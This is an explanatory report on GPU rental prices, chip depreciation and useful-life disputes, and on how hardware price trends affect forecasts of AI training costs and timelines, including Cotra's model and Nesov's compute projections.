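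Posted prices also move differently from negotiated ones. SemiAnalysis says that providers of on-demand chips usually set a fixed price and keep it for a long time, whether the chips are fully rented or idle. A posted price can therefore stay the same after the last chip has been rented. In early November, only 30% of the H100 listings in Sarı's catalogue were confirmed as available. Fixed posted prices probably also explain why SemiAnalysis' composite index stayed at about $2.80 from October 2025 to March 2026 while contract prices rose by 38%. The index gives extra weight to the largest clouds, which post their prices.

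Price indexes also differ in which providers they include. On one day in November, on-demand H200 prices ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft. An index that includes the largest clouds will usually be higher than one that excludes them, such as CF Benchmarks' index. Sarı takes the median across providers, so a small company counts as much as Microsoft, regardless of how much each rents out.

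Contract prices are the best guide to the cost of large training runs. Most rental spending is on contracts, and SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers often sign for four or five years and for tens of thousands of chips at once. A spot index reacts faster to a shortage, but it covers capacity that a developer could hardly rely on for a two-month training run. However, buyers and sellers negotiate contract prices in private, so outsiders depend on surveys.

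### The dispute over service lives

Rents are also evidence of how long a chip stays useful, which is now part of a dispute about cloud companies' profits. These companies depreciate their chips much as TSMC depreciates its machines, so assuming a longer life raises the profit they report each year.

According to *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned research note, the largest cloud companies raised the assumed life of their servers from three or four years to six between 2020 and 2023, while smaller clouds that specialise in GPUs use four or five. SiliconANGLE calls six years the emerging standard and estimates that the longer assumed life adds about $7 billion a year to one large cloud company's operating income.

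Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching depreciation schedules a common form of fraud. He estimated that big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* put the chips' useful life at one to three years because of rapid technical progress.

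Much of the disagreement is about what counts as use. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, a December 2025 news article, quotes one expert who expects chips to break down after five to ten years but to be worth running for only three to five. In the same article, the computer scientist David Bader estimates that a GPU does 18 to 24 months of training work and then runs finished models for about five more years. Epoch AI's data on training fit Bader's first figure fairly well. The median is 3.9 years for frontier models, the largest ones, but drops to about two when Epoch AI counts all notable models.

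#### What the rents of 2026 imply

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) proposed a fair test of the industry's claim that old chips stay useful. If they do, providers should be able to charge good rents for them. H100 rents had fallen by 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.50, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the peak came from a brief scramble for short-term capacity. One-year contracts had fallen by much less, and within four months of the article, contract prices were rising steeply. By the same test, the evidence of 2026 favours longer chip lives.

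In April 2026, the contract rent of an H100 was more than twice what technical progress alone would predict. Epoch AI's purchase data imply that the price of equal computing power falls by 33% a year. The rent of an existing chip should then fall at about that rate, so a rent of $3.05 in early 2023 would have dropped to about $0.92 by April 2026. The midpoint of actual contracts was $2.40. SemiAnalysis also heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028, when the first H100s will be about six years old.

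The A100 has already reached that age. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though providers were offering 13% more of them. The spot rent rose by 20%. At Sarı's median posted price of $1.94 an hour, an A100 rented 90% of the time earns about $15,300 a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the chip cost about $13,000 to buy, in 2025 dollars. The income also has to cover the rest of the server, the building and staff, but the chip's own electricity costs only about $250 a year at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, so its owner is still far from the point where it should be switched off.

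Old chips can be cheaper for some work. Ornn calculates that producing a million tokens with the open model gpt-oss-120b costs $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The A100 and H100 figures come from different test set-ups, which may explain part of the gap between them. Software also extends a chip's life. Fortune reports that Alpine Macro, a research firm that disputes Burry's claim, says later software made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

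Prices for longer contracts suggest how quickly the market expects rents to fall. Ornn's estimates imply that in the fourth and fifth years of a five-year contract, an A100 would rent for 74% of its current one-month price, an H100 for 47% and a B200 for 31%. That is a fall of roughly 7% a year for the A100, 17% for the H100 and 25% for the B200, all slower than the 33% a year that technical progress would imply. However, these are Ornn's estimates rather than offers a customer could accept, and Ornn sells price data to people who invest in computing.

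A100s have stayed in use for a long time, but owners might replace them once the shortage ends. An A100 draws 400 watts and a B200 draws 1,000, so at Sarı's posted prices a kilowatt of power earns $4.85 an hour with A100s and $7.99 with a B200. At full use, the difference is about $27,500 a year per kilowatt. If a B200 costs $32,000 and the equipment around it costs about the same, replacing the A100s would pay for itself in a little over two years. Owners who are short of power would have good reason to switch as soon as they could buy enough B200s, if rents stayed high.

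Rents have already fallen for chips older than the A100. The median for Sarı's group of pre-2020 chips, such as the V100, fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while rents for newer chips rose. Only small providers offer most of the older chips.

A useful life of one to three years was much too short an estimate for the A100 and H100, and six years looks reasonable. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes a cloud executive whose company still rents out GPUs it has fully written off. It is unclear how long chips bought in 2026 will stay useful. They were bought during a shortage, and that shortage may explain the most profitable years of the A100 and H100 more than the chips themselves do.

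### Whether rising rents refute the "cheaper" phase

The rise in H100 rents in 2026 doesn't refute Heim's claim, which is about what happens once chip design has settled, when replacement chips offer little improvement and factories have had time to catch up. By 2026 Nvidia had replaced the H100 with Blackwell and then with Rubin, the cost of memory was rising, and demand was growing faster than supply.

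The rise does show that an aging design does not by itself make a chip cheaper. In a shortage, the price depends on what the most eager customers will pay, and SemiAnalysis argues that companies whose AI tools return five to ten times their cost could pay much more than they do now. For a developer who had to rent, the 70% rise in the H200's rent over two months temporarily cancelled most of the benefit of a twofold saving.

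A shortage also undermines one apparent piece of evidence for Heim, the long lives of old chips. These chips stayed in use in 2026 because computing had become expensive, not because progress had slowed. SemiAnalysis notes that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. Companies that already owned A100s and H100s earned money from the extra years, but developers who rented them saved nothing.

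It is uncertain how long such a premium lasts. After the 2023 boom, the composite H100 price fell from $6.62 to $2.79 over about two years, and then contract prices began to rise again within a few months. If the November 2026 cuts mark the start of a similar decline, rents may fall a long way even though no chip design has settled. A better test of Heim's claim would need a chip that stayed the best available for several years while supply caught up with demand, and no AI chip since 2023 has met either condition.

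## Forecasting studies: the effect on the cost of training

Forecasts of AI progress use hardware prices to estimate how large a training run a developer can afford:

affordable computation = spending × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar here means all the computation a dollar buys, so it rises if chips get faster, get cheaper or last longer. A developer who spends $1 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The cost of a run of fixed size falls by the same factor as FLOP per dollar rises.

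### One training run on four price paths

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion in 2030, and a developer repeats exactly the same run in 2035 and 2040.

| After 2030 | Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Cost in 2035 | Cost in 2040 | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve at the 2023–2025 rate | 49% | $136 million | $19 million | 54 times |
| Chips improve more slowly | 37% | $207 million | $43 million | 23 times |
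| Designs settle and all three of Cotra's savings arrive | 23% | $354 million | $125 million | 8 times |
| Designs settle and buyers get none of the savings | 0% | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |

The first rate is the one Epoch AI measured in chip purchases, and the second is close to what several of the forecasts below assume. The third spreads Cotra's eightfold saving evenly over ten years, but the part that comes from longer service life would probably come early. If that were the only saving, the run would cost $500 million in 2040.

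An eightfold saving equals about five years of progress at 49% a year. After that, the gap in cost widens quickly. By 2040 the run costs nearly seven times as much on the settled path as it would if chips kept improving at 49% a year. By 2050 it still costs $125 million on the settled path, compared with about $340,000 if chips keep improving.

### Cotra's forecast and the 2022 tournament

Cotra's model has no separate phase in which designs settle. It halves the price of compute every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Starting from the model's 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, a steady pace would reach that ceiling around 2078. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the ceiling allows half as many tenfold improvements as the previous 60 years brought. Someone who doubts that chips would get cheaper after designs settle can reflect that in the model only by choosing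 a longer halving time or a lower ceiling.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gives some idea of how much a longer halving time matters. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests), and 31 or 32 of these answered each relevant question. The institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left everything else unchanged, including the number of FLOP that transformative AI would need.

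| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 (raised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |
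| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* identifies the growth of spending as the biggest single cause of the drop from 46% to 20%, with the price of computation also important. Cotra expected a developer to spend $100 billion on the largest training run in 2040, while the superforecasters' figures imply about $130 million. The difference in price was smaller. Under Cotra's 2020 inputs, a dollar buys only about 2.4 times as much computation in 2040 as under the superforecasters' inputs, and about seven times as much in 2050. The superforecasters also expected faster algorithmic progress, which made up part of the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

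The superforecasters themselves didn't believe the 20% figure. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.75%. They would probably have rejected other parts of the model too.

#### Two different questions about price

The figures of 2.5 and 4.1 years refer to different prices. The tournament asked for the lowest retail price, at a chip's release, of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor. Cotra estimated the lower price that a large AI company would pay, and included the gains from specialising chips for AI, which didn't count for the tournament. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether a new technology such as optical computing would cut prices in the longer run. The superforecasters gave price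 forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the institute calculated the 4.1 years from those.

A question about launch prices also leaves out most of what Heim meant by "cheaper". If Nvidia halved the price of a five-year-old chip, or if owners kept their chips for twice as long, the launch price would be the same. The tournament's questions hardly covered the savings from a settled design, so the slower rate is poor evidence that superforecasters doubted those savings.

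#### What each side got wrong

The superforecasters and Cotra both initially underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy at the start of their forecasts. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best GPUs already provided about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That was six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and ten times Cotra's original figure for 2025, though only slightly above Cotra's 2022 revision. Their forecasts of how long the price of computation will take to halve cover decades, so it is too early to judge them.

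The superforecasters did much worse on spending. OpenAI spent about $40 million training GPT-4 in 2022, already more than their median forecast for the end of 2024. Their price and spending forecasts together imply that the first training run of 10^26 FLOP would come around the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed that size in February 2025.

Cotra's $1 billion figure for 2025 was too high, but probably not by much. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, Nesov (2025) estimates that developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s for perhaps three and a half months. At late-2024 contract rents of about $2 an hour per H100, such a run would have cost roughly $510 million. Cotra had become less confident in the $1 billion figure in 2022, after technology shares fell.

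### How Cotra's timeline has fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in the 2020 report and 2040 by August 2022. Most later assessments put it sooner still, though not mainly because hardware prices fell faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, and the large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the actual factor is 3.

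The error started with a finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, falling 44-fold in seven years. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for transformative AI would fall more slowly, because researchers find it easier to make progress on a narrow, well-defined task. Later work found that progress varied widely between tasks and was faster on hard ones, where more room for improvement remained. The superforecasters had to forecast this same image-recognition measure, and their halving time of 1.6 years was also too long. Improvement by a factor of 3 a year halves the computation needed in under eight months.

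John Crox tested a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Epoch AI's figures for the growth of computation and algorithms moved the model's median date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to 2030. A wrong guess about settled chip designs could hardly have moved it as far, because with the corrected figures the model predicts human-level AI before designs have had time to settle.

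Cotra's expectations have also changed. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year. By early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". That summer, Cotra reconsidered a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though the result was ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

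### When spending stops growing

Chip prices would matter much more if AI took longer to arrive and developers ran out of money. Nesov calculates how sharp the change would be. GPT-4's training system in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s. Nesov expected OpenAI to use a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. That site would have about 160 times the computing speed of the 2022 system, which works out to growth of 3.55 times a year over four years.

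Most of that growth came from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion to build in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, including everything around the chips. At the same pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to become far more profitable first. If spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

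If chip design settled, Cotra's three savings would make the largest affordable system eight times as powerful, and then growth would stop. The second 2,000-fold increase would never come without more money or a new kind of hardware.

The first part of Nesov's forecast has held up, but the slowdown may start before spending levels off. Epoch AI (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Nesov's figure for Abilene was about 1.1 million. Nesov's $140 billion system of 2028 would equal about 15 million, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies could still reach Nesov's 2028 figure by announcing bigger sites or training one model across several, but they would have to build very quickly.

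#### Would flat spending also stop chips from improving?

A commenter on the post questioned why price-performance would keep growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. Better chips have needed ever more research. If developers stopped increasing their spending on chips, Nvidia and its suppliers would lack the growing revenue to pay for that research, and improvement might drop to nearly zero.

Nesov replied that the 1.4 was a reference point rather than a confident prediction. The trend in price-performance had continued through several changes in what drove it. Chips also take years to develop, so research paid for in the 2020s would still bring gains in the 2030s. If the trend did stop, the slowdown would be worse than the post described. The reader conceded that sales of phones and other products might keep paying for research on transistors.

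The reader has found a likely route to a settled design, but "nearly zero" goes too far, because a flat budget still pays for the same number of engineers. Suppose each doubling of performance costs twice as much as the one before, and the first takes two years. On a flat budget, the next two would take four and eight years. Performance would still increase eightfold in 14 years, although makers would have less and less reason to replace their chips.

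#### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter proposed avoiding prices altogether:

training computation = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² produced × share used in the run × training time

FLOP per dollar changes whenever profit margins change, and counting chip area avoids this distortion. For the next three years, the commenter expected speed per area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, area produced by 1.65, and the share used for one run by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give about 3.3 a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. After the slowdown, the commenter expected speed per area to grow by 1.2 a year and production by 1.3, or about 1.56 combined.

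Nesov thought margins mattered less than this suggests. Removing all margins would cut the full cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save 2.8 of the 22 years. Nesov also argued that a single company would run out of money long before it could buy all the world's chips, but accepted that spending might grow by about 10% a year after 2028. That would raise the total annual growth factor from 1.4 to 1.54, almost the same as the commenter's figure, and bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

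The two calculations agree only if chips also get cheaper. If production of chip area grows by 30% a year and spending by 10%, the price of a given area must fall by about 15% a year. Nearly half of the yearly gain in price-performance would then come from the kind of saving Heim described. After ten years, a $32,000 B200 would sell for about $6,000, slightly less than it costs to make today. Production costs and margins would have to fall a lot for that to happen, so growth of 1.55 times a year looks optimistic even if chips keep improving by 20% a year.

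Another commenter had expected Nvidia's margins mostly to disappear by 2030, though in late 2026 they were still high.

#### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how growth in computing affects an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In the study's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Nesov's slowdown from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year makes growth about 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale, so a time horizon that had doubled every six months would then double about every 22 months.

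Under that rule, better algorithms can't make up for expensive chips. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, slower growth in computing couldn't halve the overall rate of progress, so the rule requires algorithmic progress to slow down too, perhaps because researchers need computing for their experiments. The study tested its theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. This is good evidence that more computation lengthens the time horizon, but comparing models within a family can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on computing.

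### Why the time span of a forecast matters

A settled design would make little difference for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Publications* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a developer's spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has recently, and price-performance grows by 49% a year, the developer will have about 36 times as much computing after two years. If chips stopped improving and got no cheaper, it would have 16 times as much, and would reach 36 times about seven months later. If Cotra's savings were spread evenly over ten years, the delay would be three months.

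Near-term forecasts therefore depend mainly on whether investors keep paying and whether suppliers can keep up. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current growth in computing can continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. Construction time also limits growth, and cutting the price of an existing chip would not shorten it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

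In the 2030s, improvements in price-performance could start to matter more than growth in spending. Cotra assumed that spending would eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. If price-performance still grew by 40% a year, a developer could afford a training run ten times as large after about six years. If designs settled and Cotra's three savings arrived at a steady rate, it would take just under ten years. If buyers got none of the savings, it would take 78 years. The differences between these cases are small enough to ignore in a forecast for 2028, but not in one for 2045.

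### How current models treat hardware prices

Some recent forecasts start from chip production instead of prices. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates the computing available in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean multiplies a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the chip area produced, so the world's AI computing grows about 2.25 times a year. The leading company's share also grows about 1.5 times a year, so its computing grows 3.4 times a year.

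In this forecast, Dean calculates the price rather than assuming it. The full cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 is forecast to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Dean expects an average chip of a given size to become about 3.6 times as fast over the same period, which accounts for all of the fall. The implied cost of an H100-sized piece of chip rises from about $33,000 in 2023 to $36,000 in 2027, so the forecast includes no saving from chips of a given size becoming cheaper.

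Dean's production figures suggest that settled designs would have a benefit missing from Cotra's list, which is faster growth in production. Dean expects makers of memory and packaging to double their raw capacity each year, but lowers this to 1.65 times because newer designs are harder to make and require changes to production lines. If designs settled and that difficulty disappeared, production could grow by nearly 2 times a year. This would offset much of the loss of the 1.35-fold annual gain in efficiency, so total computing would still grow by about 2 times a year instead of 2.25. The benefit would last only until about 2027, after which Dean expects a shortage of wafers, which a settled design wouldn't relieve, to limit growth in production to 1.25 times a year.

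An interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 does include one of Cotra's savings. It calculates FLOP per dollar as a chip's speed multiplied by its service life and divided by a fixed price of $5,000, chosen to match the price-performance of the time. The service life depends on how fast chips are improving:

service life in years = 1.2 ÷ (g + 0.1)

Here g is the yearly growth in speed. Owners keep chips for three years if chips improve by 30% a year, and for 12 years if chips stop improving. With the longer life, each dollar buys four times as much computation. This saving is larger than Cotra's factor of 2, but it assumes that chips last 12 years. If 5% broke down each year, the average chip would work for only about nine of those years.

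The model cannot represent learning by doing, cheaper research or lower margins, because it keeps the price at $5,000. The saving from longer service life also comes too late to affect its main result, a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, when chips are still improving. The 90th percentile is 2084, so longer-lived chips can affect the later part of the forecast much more than the median.

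Europe 2031's more recent *Compute Forecast* measures the world's AI computing by the power it draws, and leaves out prices and chip performance. It projects an increase from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Yearly growth slows to 1.25 times by the end of that period, mainly because ASML can make only so many extreme ultraviolet machines. A gigawatt of old chips counts the same as a gigawatt of new ones, so the forecast would be the same if chip designs settled tomorrow, even though the world would have far less computation in 2031 than if they kept improving.
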